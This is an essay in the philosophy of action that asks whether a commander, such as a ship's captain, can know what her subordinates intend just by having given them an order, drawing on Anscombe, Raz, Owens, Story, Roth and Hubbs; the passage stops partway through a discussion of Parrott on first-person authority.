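# Whether a Commander Can Know What a Subordinate Intends Without Observing It

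## The question and the ideas it depends on

People usually know what they intend without watching what they do, and they find out what others intend from what those others do and say. Some philosophers think authority is an exception, and that a commander whose subordinates obey an order can know something about them simply through having given it. The subject lies between the philosophy of action and epistemology, the theory of knowledge, and takes many of its terms from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957).

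The standard example is a ship's captain. In *Authoritative Knowledge*, Piñeros Glasscock (2020) imagines a Captain O'Heguemon who, from the lower cabin of her ship, uses a speakerphone to order her sailors in the upper cabin to clean the main cabin's floors by the end of the day. She does not check on them, but believes, solely because she gave the order, that the floors will be clean by the next morning. The crew are competent and obedient, and they finish in time. Piñeros Glasscock holds that the captain's belief was knowledge. He calls it authoritative knowledge, which is knowledge gained by exercising practical authority. Practical authority is the standing to settle by an order what someone else is to do. It differs from an expert's authority, since a doctorate in biology gives its holder a claim to be believed about biology but no power to command anyone. The captain is a commander,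 or principal, because she gives an order she has the standing to give, and the sailors are her subordinates.

### What the captain might know

There are four things that the captain might know once she has put down the speakerphone:

- that she gave the order;
- that the sailors intend to clean the floor, an intention being a state of being set on doing something, which guides action and further planning;
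- that they are cleaning it;
- that the floor will be clean.

Some of these can easily be true when others are not. If the loudspeaker upstairs is broken, the captain has spoken her order but no sailor intends anything as a result. If the crew mean to start after supper, they have the intention but are not yet cleaning. They might also set to work and find that the ship has no water to spare. Kevin Falvey, a philosopher of action whom Schwenkler (2011) quotes in *Perception and Practical Knowledge*, describes someone who puts a kettle on a broken stove. He says she was trying to make tea but was not making it, because in those circumstances she could not have made any. A crew without water is likewise trying to clean the floor but not cleaning it. The sailors might also be cleaning the floor but stop halfway, so that it is still dirty in the morning. Or a passenger could mop it before any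 sailor starts.

Whether a commander can know what a subordinate intends is a question about the sailors' minds, but much of the literature is about their work and its results. In Piñeros Glasscock's example, the captain's belief is about the floors she has ordered the sailors to clean. He models her on Anscombe's director of a building project, who knows what the house he gives orders for is like although he cannot see it. Piñeros Glasscock also rejects a rival explanation, on which the captain reasons that she is exercising her authority to the effect that something be so, that when she does this it generally is so, and therefore that it will be so. Neither premise is about what any sailor intends. A floor that gets cleaned after an order to clean it is usually cleaned by people who meant to clean it, but showing that the captain knows about the floor does not yet show that she knows what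 they intend.

### Three senses of "without observing"

The captain does not watch the sailors, so in one sense whatever she learns about their intentions, she learns without observation. If they answer "Aye, captain" over the speaker, she learns what they intend by taking their word for it, which is how people learn most of what they know about one another's plans.

A stricter sense of "without observing" rules out any sign from the subordinate, such as a reply, footsteps overhead or the clank of buckets. The captain could still infer that the crew will obey her now because it always has. She may well know something this way, but a passenger who had heard the order and read the ship's log could make the same forecast. The strictest sense therefore also rules out inference from past obedience, and the captain's knowledge begins to look different from everyone else's only in this sense.

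Piñeros Glasscock argues that the captain's knowledge of the floors is direct in the strictest sense, meaning that its warrant (whatever makes a true belief knowledge) does not come from an inference from her other beliefs. In his example, a baker who hears a kitchen timer knows directly that a timer is going off, but she has to use her belief that she set it for thirty minutes to infer that thirty minutes have passed. Direct knowledge can still need other beliefs in the background. The baker could not think that a timer was going off if she did not know what a timer was, but she does not reason from that knowledge. Similarly, the captain might have to believe that her crew is obedient to know anything about the floors, but her knowledge can still be direct as long as she does not use that belief as a premise.

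This makes the strictest sense hard to apply to real commanders. A captain would give the same orders with the same confidence whether she inferred her crew's intentions from their record or merely remembered the record without reasoning from it. Asking her how it felt would not show which she had done. Sarah Paul, whose account of how people know their own actions Piñeros Glasscock considers the best inferential one, holds that such inferences can be quick and unconscious.

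### Knowing one's own mind and knowing another's

The self-other asymmetry is the difference between how people know their own minds and how they know other people's. A sailor can say at once what he is about to do, but his shipmate has to infer it from the bucket in his hand or ask him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) distinguishes two claims behind this contrast. The first is that self-knowledge is especially secure, and the second is that people reach it, at least sometimes, by a method that nobody else can use on them. Alex Byrne, in his half of Byrne and Boyle's *Self-Knowledge and Transparency* (2011), calls the greater security "privileged access" and the special method "peculiar access", and adds that neither entails the other.

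In 1949, Gilbert Ryle held that people learn about themselves in much the way they learn about others, but somewhat better because they are always present to witness their own behaviour. On this view, self-knowledge has security but no special method. A special method could also lack security, since a method that only its owner can use might be a bad one. Even secure beliefs about oneself can be wrong. In the encyclopedia's example, Kate trusts her mother but believes her therapist when he tells her that she distrusts her mother.

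For commanders, how they know a subordinate's intention matters more than how secure that knowledge is. A captain with thirty years at sea might be wrong about what her crew will set out to do less often than a raw recruit is wrong about his own plans. Her access would be more secure than his, but this would not be puzzling, because it would come from long experience with crews. The puzzling claim is that giving an order lets a commander know what a sailor intends without relying on signs or track records at all. Some philosophers go further and hold that authority removes the asymmetry between commander and subordinate.

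Others doubt that there is much asymmetry to remove. Peter Carruthers argues that we use a single "mindreading" system to interpret both other people's minds and our own from sensory data. If he is right, the sailor is also interpreting himself, though with better evidence, and a captain would need more evidence rather than a new kind of access to know the sailor's intentions as well as he does. Well-known experiments that Nisbett and Wilson reported in 1977 support this view. People choosing among identical products explained their choice by the quality of the one they picked, when its position seemed to have driven the choice. That finding is about why people chose as they did, and Wilson later accepted that it does not apply to responses that the conscious self causes. A sailor could be wrong about why he obeys and still know that he means to clean the floor.

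### Evans and Moran on how people know their own minds

The most discussed proposal for a special method of knowing one's own mind is Gareth Evans's, from 1982. He wrote that to answer whether he thinks there will be a third world war, he must attend to "precisely the same outward phenomena" as he would to answer whether there will be one. To find out whether one believes something, one considers whether it is true. Philosophers call this transparency, because one looks through the belief to the world. Merlo and Wright (2020), in *Eyes Directed Outward*, reject the "must", since a person may know, without thinking about world affairs, that she has never considered the matter and has no view. Their objection still allows that one can answer in Evans's way. *Seeing Through Ourselves* (2025), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, counts accounts built on this idea among the more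 promising explanations of self-knowledge.

Byrne treats the procedure as an inference from "p" to "I believe that p". The premise is very poor evidence for the conclusion, because there are many truths that a given person has no beliefs about. But nobody infers from a premise without believing it, so anyone who draws the conclusion is right. Merlo and Wright reply that reasoning can be guaranteed to reach a true conclusion and still be too irrational to give knowledge. Either way, the method works only for one's own beliefs, since someone who inferred from "it will rain" that André believes it will rain would often be wrong.

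Intention needs a different outward question. Richard Moran connects self-knowledge with deliberation: a person can say what she believes because it is up to her to make up her mind about it, and he thinks we know our intentions and actions in much the same way. Antonia Peacocke states the parallel in *Knowing Yourself is Something You Do* (2018): one can ascribe an intention to oneself by deciding, which answers the question of what one intends by answering the question of what to do. A sailor who is asked whether he means to clean the floor before supper may answer by thinking about the floor, the supper and the captain's temper, and then deciding whether to clean it.

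O'Brien (2003), in *Moran on Agency and Self-knowledge*, finds a gap in this picture that matters for commanders. Moran distinguishes authority in the sense of knowing best from authority in the sense of a thing's being up to me. O'Brien agrees that agency is central to self-knowledge, but she asks why someone should know what she believes just because the belief is up to her. She would look for the answer in a practical awareness that comes with being led by reasons, which even a small child could have before he fully grasps what a belief is. What the sailors are to do is also, in one sense, up to the captain, but that doesn't yet explain how she could know what they intend. O'Brien's question arises even when a person decides for herself, and the captain faces the added difficulty that the sailors still have to make up their own minds.

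Byrne objects to Moran on different grounds. He says people often know their minds without deliberating, because they made them up long ago. For intention, he proposes an inference from "I will do it" to "I intend to do it". A marathon runner who knows that he will wear down his shoes, without intending to, looks like a counterexample. Byrne answers that people don't draw the inference when they take their belief about what they will do to rest on good evidence, as the runner does with his belief about his shoes. The method fails with other people for two reasons. First, beliefs about what someone else will do almost always rest on evidence. Second, the other person may not intend what he is about to do, as when André is about to step on an ant without meaning to. A captain with direct knowledge of what her crew will do would avoid the first problem but not the second, since a crew that drags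 wet canvas across a floor can clean it without meaning to.

### Anscombe on knowledge without observation

Non-observational knowledge is knowledge that does not rest on perceiving the thing known or signs of it. Anscombe's first example is knowing the position of one's own limbs. A man can usually say whether his knee is bent even though "nothing shews him the position of his limbs", in the words Yin (2020) quotes. On Yin's reading, the man may well have sensations of position, but he does not use them as clues. *Anscombe and Wittgenstein on Knowledge 'without Observation'* traces the example to Wittgenstein, Anscombe's teacher, and credits her with extending it from limbs to intentions.

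Anscombe extends the idea of knowledge without observation to intentional actions. A woman who opens a window knows that she is opening it without having to find out, but if the window throws a spot of light on the wall, she has to notice the light to know that she is causing it. Lam (2023), in *Dialectic Delicacies in Arguing for Agential Knowledge*, defines observation as covering anything one can notice, including the fact that one is tapping one's foot. Onlookers may notice that Ellie, who is up a tree, is rescuing a cat, but Ellie, who is doing the rescuing, does not know this by noticing it. People can also notice that their legs are crossed, so the definition awkwardly counts Anscombe's own example of knowledge without observation as observation. Knowledge of one's limbs probably differs from knowledge of one's actions, because one can know where one's leg is when someone else has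 put it there, whereas Ellie's knowledge seems to depend on her doing the rescuing herself.

Byrne reads "without observation" as "not resting on evidence", and he warns against applying the phrase to everything that follows from what someone knows in this way. Someone who intends to paint a wall yellow may know without observation that she will paint it. Her painting it implies that the wall will exist tomorrow, but Anscombe would not say she also knows this without observation. Likewise, a captain could know without observation that the floor will be clean and still need ordinary evidence that her ship has a crew.

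Philosophers still disagree about what warrants an agent's knowledge of her own acts, because such knowledge sometimes seems to depend on observation. A painter who means to paint a wall yellow but has picked up a tin of white by mistake is not painting it yellow, and it seems that she has to look to find that out. Kieran Setiya argues that an agent who knows how to do something, and knows that she is able to, has warrant for the belief that comes with deciding to do it. Schwenkler objects that able people sometimes fail, and that someone who wants a perfectly even yellow has to see how the paint is going on. He proposes that knowledge of one's own action is special because it helps cause the action, and that it may draw on the senses. This is close to Anscombe's idea of practical knowledge as the cause of what it understands. O'Brien and Yannig Luthra argue that rational agents are entitled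 to beliefs about their own intentional acts without needing evidence. Lam replies that their argument neither proves that this entitlement exists nor explains where it would come from.

Paul's account is the easiest to apply to the captain. Paul says that an agent knows what she intends, knows that she generally does what she intends, and infers from this what she is doing. A sailor can reason this way about himself, but the captain would first have to know what he intends before she could reason this way about him.

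## What a command gives to the person commanded

By giving her sailors an order, the captain may learn a good deal about what they have decided if the order passes an intention on to them, but she learns little if it only gives them something to take into account. Philosophers have described commands as giving reasons, imposing obligations, demanding deference or handing over intentions. To compare these views, we can assume that the speaker in the upper cabin works and that the captain knows the sailors heard an order she had the standing to give.

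### Orders as reasons

Joseph Raz developed the most influential version of the view that commands give reasons, which Story (2020) explains and then rejects in *Essays Concerning the Social Dimensions of Human Agency*. An ordinary reason counts for or against doing something. Raz adds exclusionary reasons, which are reasons not to act on certain other reasons. On his view, a command usually gives the person commanded a reason to do the thing commanded and a reason not to act on certain considerations against it. Raz calls this combination a protected reason.

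Owens, in *What Is the Problem with Authority?*, gives the example of an officer who orders a soldier to confiscate a car. The order gives the soldier a reason to take the car and a reason to leave aside the inconvenience to the motorist and the damage to relations between the army and the public. These count against taking the car, but it was the officer's job to weigh them before she gave the order. She cannot exclude every consideration, however. If the owner needed the car to save his own life, the soldier would still have to take that into account. Raz thinks authority is normally justified by helping people act on reasons they already have better than they would by working things out for themselves.

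Knowles (2007), in *The Domain of Authority*, describes a soldier in a trench wondering whether to advance. Advancing could remove a threat to him and his comrades, but it is more dangerous than staying put. Once the officer orders an advance, these considerations no longer count, so the soldier isn't supposed to add the order to them, even as one that outweighs the rest. Knowles accepts that the soldier can still deliberate. Doing so is pointless because the order settles what he ought to do, but the order doesn't determine what he will decide.

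An officer who knows that she has given a valid order therefore knows that the soldier has a protected reason to advance. He has this reason even if he has resolved to stay in the trench. Story points out that someone can recognise overwhelming reason to do something without being set on doing it, and Owens mentions a patient who believes his doctor's advice that he ought to go to hospital but is too frightened to go. To conclude that the soldier intends to advance, the officer would also need to assume that he generally does what he has most reason to do. If she knew this from his record, she would be making the kind of inference that the strictest sense of "without observing" rules out.

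A subordinate can also have the intention without the reason. Knowles argues that all earthly authority has a limited domain, and cites John Locke's sergeant, who could order a soldier to march up to the mouth of a cannon but not to hand over a penny. A soldier who did not know this might well hand over the penny. He would then intend to do what the sergeant told him to do, although the sergeant had no power to give him a protected reason to do it.

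### Orders as obligations and demands for deference

Owens thinks Raz has left out part of what a command does. He defines commanding someone to do something as communicating the intention to put them under an obligation to do it, where the communication itself creates the obligation. He agrees with Raz that obligations exclude some competing reasons, but adds that breaking one makes a person open to blame. People might think someone foolish for ignoring a decisive reason, but they won't blame him unless he had an obligation. Owens also holds that when a subordinate obeys a binding order, responsibility for the act passes to the commander. If an officer orders a soldier to take a car and the motorist complains, the soldier can send him to the officer, although the soldier still has to answer for anything the order left to him, such as which car to take.

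The intention in this definition is the officer's intention to put the soldier under an obligation. The soldier can't adopt that intention and carry it out, because he is not the one imposing the obligation. So if Owens is right, an officer who knows that she has given a binding order knows that the soldier has a duty to take the car, that he is open to blame if he doesn't, and that she must answer for it if he obeys. She does not know whether he intends to take it. Even seeing him drive it away would not show that he had obeyed her in Owens's sense, since obeying means acting because one recognises the obligation. Some subordinates do what they were told because it was a good idea anyway, or because they know that everyone else will comply.

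In *The Relational Conception of Practical Authority*, Adams builds on Raz's work but treats a command as one person's demand that another defer to her. When a child asks why he should go to bed, a parent can answer "Because I told you to" without discussing the benefits of sleep. A stranger could not give that answer. Adams also compares a boss's command to attend a meeting with a coworker's request to attend. An employee may decide that her other work outweighs the coworker's request, but the boss's command obliges her to attend even if she is very busy.

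Adams's account relies more on the hearer's psychology than Raz's or Owens's, because it holds that a command works only if the hearer recognises what the speaker is trying to do. A traffic officer who shouts "stop" at a driver fails to command him if he takes it as a joke. If he recognises that she intends to bind him and accepts her authority, he takes himself to have a duty to stop. Adams adds that he will then form an intention to stop "under favorable conditions". To know what he intended, the officer would have to know that he accepted her authority and that those conditions held. A sulky sailor might accept that the captain is in charge and that he has a duty to clean the floor, but still go back to his hammock.

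### Orders as intentions

The captain could know all the sailors' reasons and duties described so far and still not know what any of them intends. Story's own account connects the order more closely to their intentions. He uses "directive" for any way of telling someone to do something, from a military order to a request for the salt. On his account, a directive communicates the speaker's intention for the hearer, who typically adopts it and acts on it without deliberating again about whether to do so.

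Story's first example is a phone call from his wife, who wanted him to find a document at home. She told him to look in the filing cabinet, then under the bed, and then in a drawer of the coffee table, where he found it. She had a better idea of where it was, and it was quicker for her to decide where he should look than to explain what she knew and let him decide. This saved effort only because he did not reconsider each instruction. Story argues that directives present actions as things to be done, whereas advice presents them as things to consider. He thinks even Raz's protected reasons leave the hearer too much to work out, because they need not exclude considerations that the commander never took into account.

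Story also describes giving orders from the commander's point of view. The owner of a lawn-mowing company asks herself which lawn her employees will mow tomorrow. She doesn't normally ask how to get them to mow it, because she can take for granted that they will do as she says. Story thinks this makes little sense if all she can do is give them a reason, since they would still have to decide for themselves what to do.

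Story takes his central idea from Abraham Roth's *Shared Agency and Contralateral Commitments* (2004), which uses it to help explain how people act together. Roth begins with how one person acts on her own earlier decisions. Someone who decides on Monday to go shopping on Friday does not have to decide again when Friday comes. If she did, her decision on Monday would not have settled anything. Roth calls deciding again "re-issuing" the intention, and claims that people can also act on someone else's intention without re-issuing it. If Lisa intends that a friend go to the store and tells him so, he can go because she has decided that he will, much as he could go because he had decided it himself the day before. Telling him makes her intention available for him to act on, as memory would make his own earlier intention available.

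Roth adds two conditions. Lisa has to communicate her intention, and her friend has to end up intending to go to the store. Otherwise, he would be walking there on purpose while the only relevant intention was Lisa's. Roth compares this with asking someone the time. The answer gives the asker something to believe straight away, and he thinks a command can similarly give the person commanded something to do. In Story's version, the commander and the subordinate have separate intentions with the same content, and both intentions originate in the commander's deliberation.

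Roth (2014), in *Prediction, Authority, and Entitlement in Shared Activity*, says that people can intend only what they think is up to them to settle. The captain can therefore intend that the sailors clean the floor only if she thinks she can settle whether they will clean it. She might be wrong, in which case she would have an intention for the sailors that none of them shared.

If a sailor adopts his captain's intention, she already knows its content because she decided what he should do, so she does not have to work it out from his behaviour. The argument that authority removes the self-other asymmetry starts from this point. However, she can know what he would intend without knowing that he has adopted her intention. That depends on uptake, meaning that the sailor understands the order and forms the intention to carry it out.

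Even after uptake, the subordinate's intention can differ from the commander's. Story describes an employee who is delivering a package when he meets someone in immediate need and abandons the delivery to help. His employer back at the office still intends that he deliver the package, but he no longer intends to. Story's account allows for this because the intention in the employee's head is his own and he can give it up.

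Story also discusses a case from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in which a sadistic drill sergeant orders a recruit to perform exhausting tasks while intending him to fail. The sergeant cannot pass on the intention his order seems to express, because he does not have it. The recruit may still form the intention to finish, because he believes the sergeant means the order. This can still be a real command on Owens's definition, since the sergeant may well intend to put the recruit under an obligation. Passing on an intention therefore cannot be what makes something a command, and Story himself claims only that directives typically pass on intentions. The sergeant would also be mistaken to infer the recruit's intention from his own.

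### An order weighed, a request and a threat

Suppose the soldier in Knowles's trench keeps deliberating after he hears the order. He thinks about the danger, the threat to his comrades and his officer's order, and then decides to advance. He and the officer now both intend that he advance, but on Roth's view he has re-issued her intention, because he treated her decision as one more reason and made up his own mind. Another soldier might ask only whether this officer has the standing to give him orders, and then advance without considering whether advancing is a good idea. Story thinks the second soldier has perhaps let the officer decide for him. Roth is more doubtful about people who grant someone authority only after hearing what she wants, because it is hard to keep what she wants from influencing whether they grant it.

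The officer can't tell these soldiers apart from the order alone, since she gave both of them the same one. If she believes that each intends to advance, she is right about both. But the first soldier intends to advance only because he judged that it was worth the danger. If he had judged otherwise, she would have given the same order and held the same belief about him. So she seems to be right about him partly by luck, unless she also knows something about how he makes decisions. She has a better claim to know what a soldier intends if he actually leaves the decision to her.

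Requests between equals seem at first to work differently from commands. In one of Owens's examples, Tom asks his friend James to help him move house. This gives James a reason to help, and loyalty may even oblige him to, but the decision remains his. If his family complain that he has left them for the day, he can blame Tom for putting him in a difficult position, but he still has to answer to them for going. If James thinks about his family and then agrees to help, he has made up his own mind, and Tom has not given him an intention.

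However, people adopt intentions from their equals too. Story counts "Can you pass the salt?" as a directive when both people take it for granted that the hearer will pass it. Roth mentions a stranger at an accident who tells someone to call an ambulance. If that person calls one straight away, he has acted on the intention of someone with no rank over him. Adopting an intention seems to depend on letting the speaker settle the question, which people often do for a friend or a stranger and sometimes refuse to do for a superior. Roth sets political and moral authority aside and says that he means only the kind of authority a person has in forming intentions. So if a captain can know what a sailor intends because the sailor has adopted the captain's intention, a dinner guest can know in the same way that her neighbour intends to pass the salt. Rank would matter only because it makes people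 readier to let someone else decide for them.

A robber who orders a cashier to hand over the money also expects her to do what he says. Owens follows Hart in calling this a coercive order, which is a request backed by a threat. The robber claims no right to the money and wants only to give the cashier a decisive reason to hand it over. He may be surer of her intention than any officer is of a soldier's, but he is sure because he knows how people behave at gunpoint. A customer behind him could be just as sure for the same reason. If the cashier weighs her life against the money and decides to hand it over, she has formed the intention herself.

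A cashier who is too frightened to deliberate is a harder case, because she seems to do what the robber says without deliberating, just as Story's compliant hearers do. But Story also requires the hearer to recognise, at least tacitly, that the speaker is in a position to settle the question for her, and the cashier recognises only that the robber has a gun. Story can therefore say that she has not adopted the robber's intention, but only because he considers why she did not deliberate as well as whether she did. A commander who knows only her own intention does not know whether her subordinate deliberated or, if not, why.

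### Is adopting an intention just a response to reasons?

A defender of the reason-giving view can reply that a sailor who starts cleaning at once has just responded quickly to a reason. Story considers this objection and illustrates it with baseball. Outfielders start running towards where a ball will land before they have had time to think, but they are still responding to reasons given by the ball's flight. A sailor might take account of the captain's authority in the same unreflective way. Handing someone an intention would then just be giving a reason to someone who responds to it promptly.

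Story accepts that he can't answer this by describing how it feels to follow an order. People with different theories may report different experiences, and a person might be deliberating without being aware of it. He argues instead from an imagined case, in which Eumaeus believes that Odysseus is his king and that kings can decide what their subjects will do. Odysseus tells him to bring him his bow at a certain time, and Eumaeus brings it. The argument runs as follows:

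1. It makes no sense to deliberate about a question that one believes is already settled.
2. Eumaeus believes that Odysseus can settle what he will do by telling him to do it.
3. So once Odysseus has told him to bring the bow, Eumaeus will not normally deliberate about whether to bring it.
4. Someone who regards the question of what he will do as settled has, in effect, an intention to do it.
5. So Eumaeus comes to intend to bring the bow without considering reasons for and against bringing it.

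Story allows that Eumaeus may want to do whatever Odysseus tells him. An opponent might say that Eumaeus reasons from this desire to the conclusion that he should bring the bow, but Story denies this because Eumaeus already regards the question of whether to bring it as settled.

The argument depends on how we understand Eumaeus's belief that Odysseus can decide what he will do. He may believe that Odysseus has the right to decide what he is to do. A lazier servant could believe this too and stay by the fire, so it is not the same as intending to bring the bow. It is closer to recognising a reason or a duty, as Raz and Owens would expect. Alternatively, Eumaeus may believe that he will in fact do whatever Odysseus decides. That fits better with his having the intention, but it presupposes that he is already disposed to obey. Story says that he might have come to his belief by deciding to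 let Odysseus decide for him, or gradually, through being told what to do many times.

The two views may also be compatible. An order could give a sailor a protected reason, and he could respond to it, without weighing anything, by adopting the intention the captain expressed. His intention would then have the content she gave it even if the reason-giving theorist is right about how he acquired it. Either way, he has to be ready to respond to her orders before she speaks, and she can't make him ready just by giving the order. She may not have to reason from his readiness, though, if Piñeros Glasscock is right that beliefs about a crew's obedience can stay in the background.

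## Whether authority removes the difference between self and other

A sailor who adopts his captain's intention means to do something she had already decided on. *Authority and self-knowledge*, a 2010 paper from the University of Texas, uses cases like this to argue that when someone with personal authority issues a command, she gives the person she commands an intention to act. Personal authority here presumably means one person's authority to give another orders, as opposed to a legislature's authority to make laws. The paper adds that giving someone an intention in this way breaks down the asymmetries that theorists of self-knowledge assume when they credit people with "privileged access" to their own minds.

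To remove the asymmetry, a captain would have to know what a sailor intends in the way that he knows it, and not just predict it well. The following argument that she does is a reconstruction, and the wording of the premises is not the paper's own:

1. A person knows what he intends by settling what he is to do.
2. A commander settles what her subordinate is to do.
3. An obedient subordinate adopts what she has settled without settling it again.
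4. So the commander knows what he intends in the same way that he does.

Moran's description of self-knowledge leaves room for this argument. In a passage quoted in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Topics in Philosophy of Mind* (2003), he says people can declare their beliefs with an authority that anyone else's "observation-based description" lacks. The captain has not observed her sailors, so it is unclear which side of this contrast she belongs on.

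### Settling a question and accepting someone else's answer

Parrott, in *Expressing First-Person Authority*, defends something close to the first premise. He thinks people can normally constitute their own beliefs, desires and intentions by judging what these ought to be. He excludes sensations, since judging that one ought to have a toothache does not produce one. *The moral development of first-person authority* also traces self-knowledge to a capacity to "author our own intentional states", but argues that Moran's ideal of rational autonomy is unsuitable for human beings and that agency can work well without it. If that is right, the premise should cover ordinary decisions, including a sailor's decision to start on the port side for no particular reason.

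The premise that people know their intentions by settling what to do is harder to use when a sailor is obeying an order, because he has left that decision to his captain. A defender could compare him with Roth's shopper, who knows on Friday what she intends because she still holds to Monday's decision. The sailor might likewise know what he intends because he has accepted the captain's decision. But the captain's knowledge would come from making that decision, which she could do even if the sailor had fallen overboard an hour earlier. So even if all three premises are true in some sense, they do not show that she knows his intention the way he does, because "settling" has to mean deciding in her case and accepting a decision in his.

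An obedient sailor depends on the captain's word for what he is to do, and a passenger within earshot could learn it the same way. This might also remove the asymmetry from the sailor's side, by making his position more like everyone else's without giving the captain a position like his. But the passenger learns only what the captain has ordered. The sailor also accepts the order, and he does not have to listen again to find out whether he has accepted it.

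### Hubbs on disobedience

The second premise, that a commander settles what her subordinate is to do, faces an objection drawn from Hubbs's *Anscombe on Intentions and Commands* (2016). Hubbs starts from several similarities Anscombe saw between giving an order and forming an intention. Both set an end for someone to bring about. Both succeed when someone carries them out, whereas a prediction succeeds by being true. And people justify both by pointing to the good of what they would bring about; evidence that it is likely to happen would justify neither.

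Borrowing a remark from Theophrastus, Aristotle's pupil, Anscombe says that when someone fails to do what he means to do, the mistake is in his performance, not his judgment. If I mean to write one word and write another, the writing needs correcting. She thinks someone who tries to carry out an order and bungles it makes the same kind of mistake.

So far, the comparison supports the argument that authority removes the asymmetry, because it makes ordering someone to do something look much like intending to do it oneself. Hubbs then points to a difference, which can be seen in the case of one sailor who scrubs the floor with a filthy mop and makes it dirtier, and another who refuses to touch it. Hubbs holds that accepting an order requires forming an intention to bring about what it specifies. The sailor with the mop therefore fails to carry out both the captain's order and his own intention.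 The sailor who refuses never took on the task, so he has not failed at anything he was trying to do.

From the captain's point of view, both sailors have failed to carry out the order. She set an end by giving it, the order stands whether or not anyone accepts it, and the floor is dirty. In one sense, she did settle what the sailors were to do, but she settled it equally for the sailor who refused and has no intention of cleaning anything.

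A person cannot disobey her own intention in this way. She would have to set herself an end and reject it at the same time, and if she rejects the end, she no longer has the intention. When someone decides for herself, setting the end and forming the intention are the same act, or as Hubbs puts it, "to set is to form". When she commands, she sets the end but someone else has to form the intention, so the first can happen without the second. Hubbs compares the commander to a voter, who can decide which side to vote for but has to wait to learn whether that side has won.

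Weakness of will is unlike disobedience, though it might seem to open a similar gap within one person. If a man decides at night to give up smoking and lights a cigarette at breakfast, either he formed the intention and then failed to keep to it, or he never quite made up his mind. It may be hard for him to tell which, and this is a good reason not to treat self-knowledge as infallible. But if he said "I have decided to stop, but I don't intend to", we wouldn't know what to make of it, whereas everyone would understand a captain who said "I have ordered them to clean it, but they don't intend to".

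Hubbs accepts that this gap might deprive a commander of some knowledge. He asks what Anscombe's director of a building project would know if his workers went on strike as soon as they heard their orders. Perhaps no house would be under construction in any sense, so the director could not know that one was. The workers would not intend to build one either. Hubbs argues that someone who forms an intention of her own never faces such a strike, because there is no separate worker whose agreement she needs.

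### Legislating for oneself

Hubbs uses the same difference to explain Anscombe's dismissive 1958 remark about Kant. She called his idea of "legislating for oneself" absurd, and compared it to describing every decision a man makes as a vote he wins one to nothing. She wrote that legislation requires the legislator to have superior power. On Hubbs's reconstruction, a law involves one party who sets an end or a limit and another who can disobey. To legislate for himself, a person would have to be both parties at once, but his setting an end just is his forming an intention, so there is no second party who could disobey.

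Hubbs does not think this refutes every ethics of self-legislation, because the self that legislates could be a group. If a crew votes to clean the floor every evening, each sailor belongs to the group that made the rule. But a sailor who voted against it, or who voted for it and now feels tired, can know what "we" have decided without intending to do his part.

The exception matters for commanders because some philosophers describe a commander and her subordinate as forming something like a single agent. Story says that when one person's intentions guide another's activities, some of the second person's practical mental states are attributable to both of them. But if the members of a group can fail to intend what the group has decided, the captain can't infer what the sailor intends from the fact that they make up one agent. Nor can she rely on his intention also being hers, because their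 agency overlaps in Story's sense only if he has taken up her intention, and she would first need to know whether he has.

### Whether obeying is a decision of the subordinate's own

Critics of the argument can say that even sailors who obey without hesitating make a decision, so the gap that opens when someone refuses is relevant to them too. A sailor who is ordered to clean the floor faces two questions, whether to clean it and whether to do what the captain says. The captain may settle the first, but the sailor has to settle the second himself. Owens's definition of obedience in *What Is the Problem with Authority?* supports this, since the sailor has to recognise the obligation the captain imposes and be moved by it.

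This objection is too strong if it assumes that a subordinate must decide afresh whether to obey each order. A sailor might decide to obey orders when he joins the ship and never think about it again. He may then obey his fortieth order of the week without deciding to, just as Roth's shopper needs no second decision on Friday.

But the sailor can change his mind whenever he likes, and the captain can't prevent it. He intends to clean the floor only as long as he goes along with the order. Suppose he hears it at noon and intends to obey, but at three o'clock decides to leave the ship at the next port and do no more work until then. He knows at once that he no longer intends to clean the floor, while the captain, whose order hasn't changed, still believes that he does. If the shopper changes her mind on Friday, by contrast, her intention from Monday no longer exists to mislead her. She might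 forget the change, but she made it herself.

The objection therefore holds even if the sailor makes no separate decision to obey. It rests on his control over whether the captain's decision continues to guide what he does, and that control would matter on most accounts that connect self-knowledge with agency.

### When the crew obey

A defender of the argument can accept everything Hubbs says about refusal and point out that these sailors did not refuse. The gap shows only that the captain could have been wrong about them, and people know many things they could have been wrong about. On this reply, the captain of an obedient crew knows what they intend, even though the captain of a mutinous crew only thinks she does.

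In Hubbs's discussion of Anscombe, a man is pumping water to replenish a house's supply. If the pipe has a hole in it, he is not replenishing the supply, although he believes he is. Hubbs defends Anscombe's view that when the pipe is sound, the man knows without observation that he is replenishing the supply, not just that he is trying to. An observer can know the same fact by looking. By the same reasoning, the possibility of a mutiny does not mean that the captain of an obedient crew knows only that she has given an order. She and a sailor could both know that he intends to clean the floor. And if Hubbs is right that accepting an order involves forming the intention to carry it out, there is such an intention for her to know about whenever the crew accept an order.

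I find this a strong reply to the claim that the mere possibility of refusal rules out knowledge, but it does much less to show that the captain knows in the same way as the sailor. If the pipe leaks, the pumper does not know that he is replenishing the supply, but he still knows that he means to. If the crew refuse, the captain still knows what she ordered and what she intended them to do, but she does not know that they intend to do it. The sailor's intention is to her what the water in the tank is to the pumper, a result that her decision brings about if all goes well. For the sailor, that intention is his own decision, or his acceptance of hers, and he would still know of it if the mop fell apart in his hands.

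So if the captain does have direct knowledge of what her sailors intend, it resembles an agent's knowledge of what he is bringing about in the world. It is only similar to a sailor's knowledge of his own intention, and the asymmetry between self and other remains. She would still be able to know another person's mind without observing him, which is much more than most philosophers have allowed.

We can see the difference by asking the captain and the sailor how each knows that the sailor intends to clean the floor. Longworth's *On Being Known* (2014) describes an immediate insight that people have into some of their own mental states, where there is no good answer to how they know. If the sailor replies that the captain told him to, he has explained why he intends it, not how he knows. But when the captain says "because I told him to", she has sensibly explained how she knows. Someone who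 accepts the first premise may object that people can answer in their own case that they have made up their minds. Even then, the captain can't give that answer about the sailor, since she can say only that she has made up her own mind.

### Whom to believe about the sailor's mind

Parrott suggests another way to compare them, by looking at when we take people's word. If a stranger sincerely says she wants a beet salad for lunch, we normally believe her, and would believe her over anyone else who told us what she wanted. Parrott calls this deferential trust. We also give it to experts such as car mechanics, but he notes two differences between the cases.

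An expert usually becomes more credible by citing evidence. If a mechanic says the timing belt is broken, and adds that nine in ten cars of that make need a new one at this mileage, a sceptical owner has more reason to believe him. Parrott contrasts this with a man who says he believes that someone in his department is out to get him. He ascribes this belief to himself because his therapist has diagnosed him as paranoid and he has noticed himself watching his colleagues furtively. He admits he has no reason to think any colleague is plotting. His evidence is decent, but citing it makes us less willing to defer to him about what he believes.

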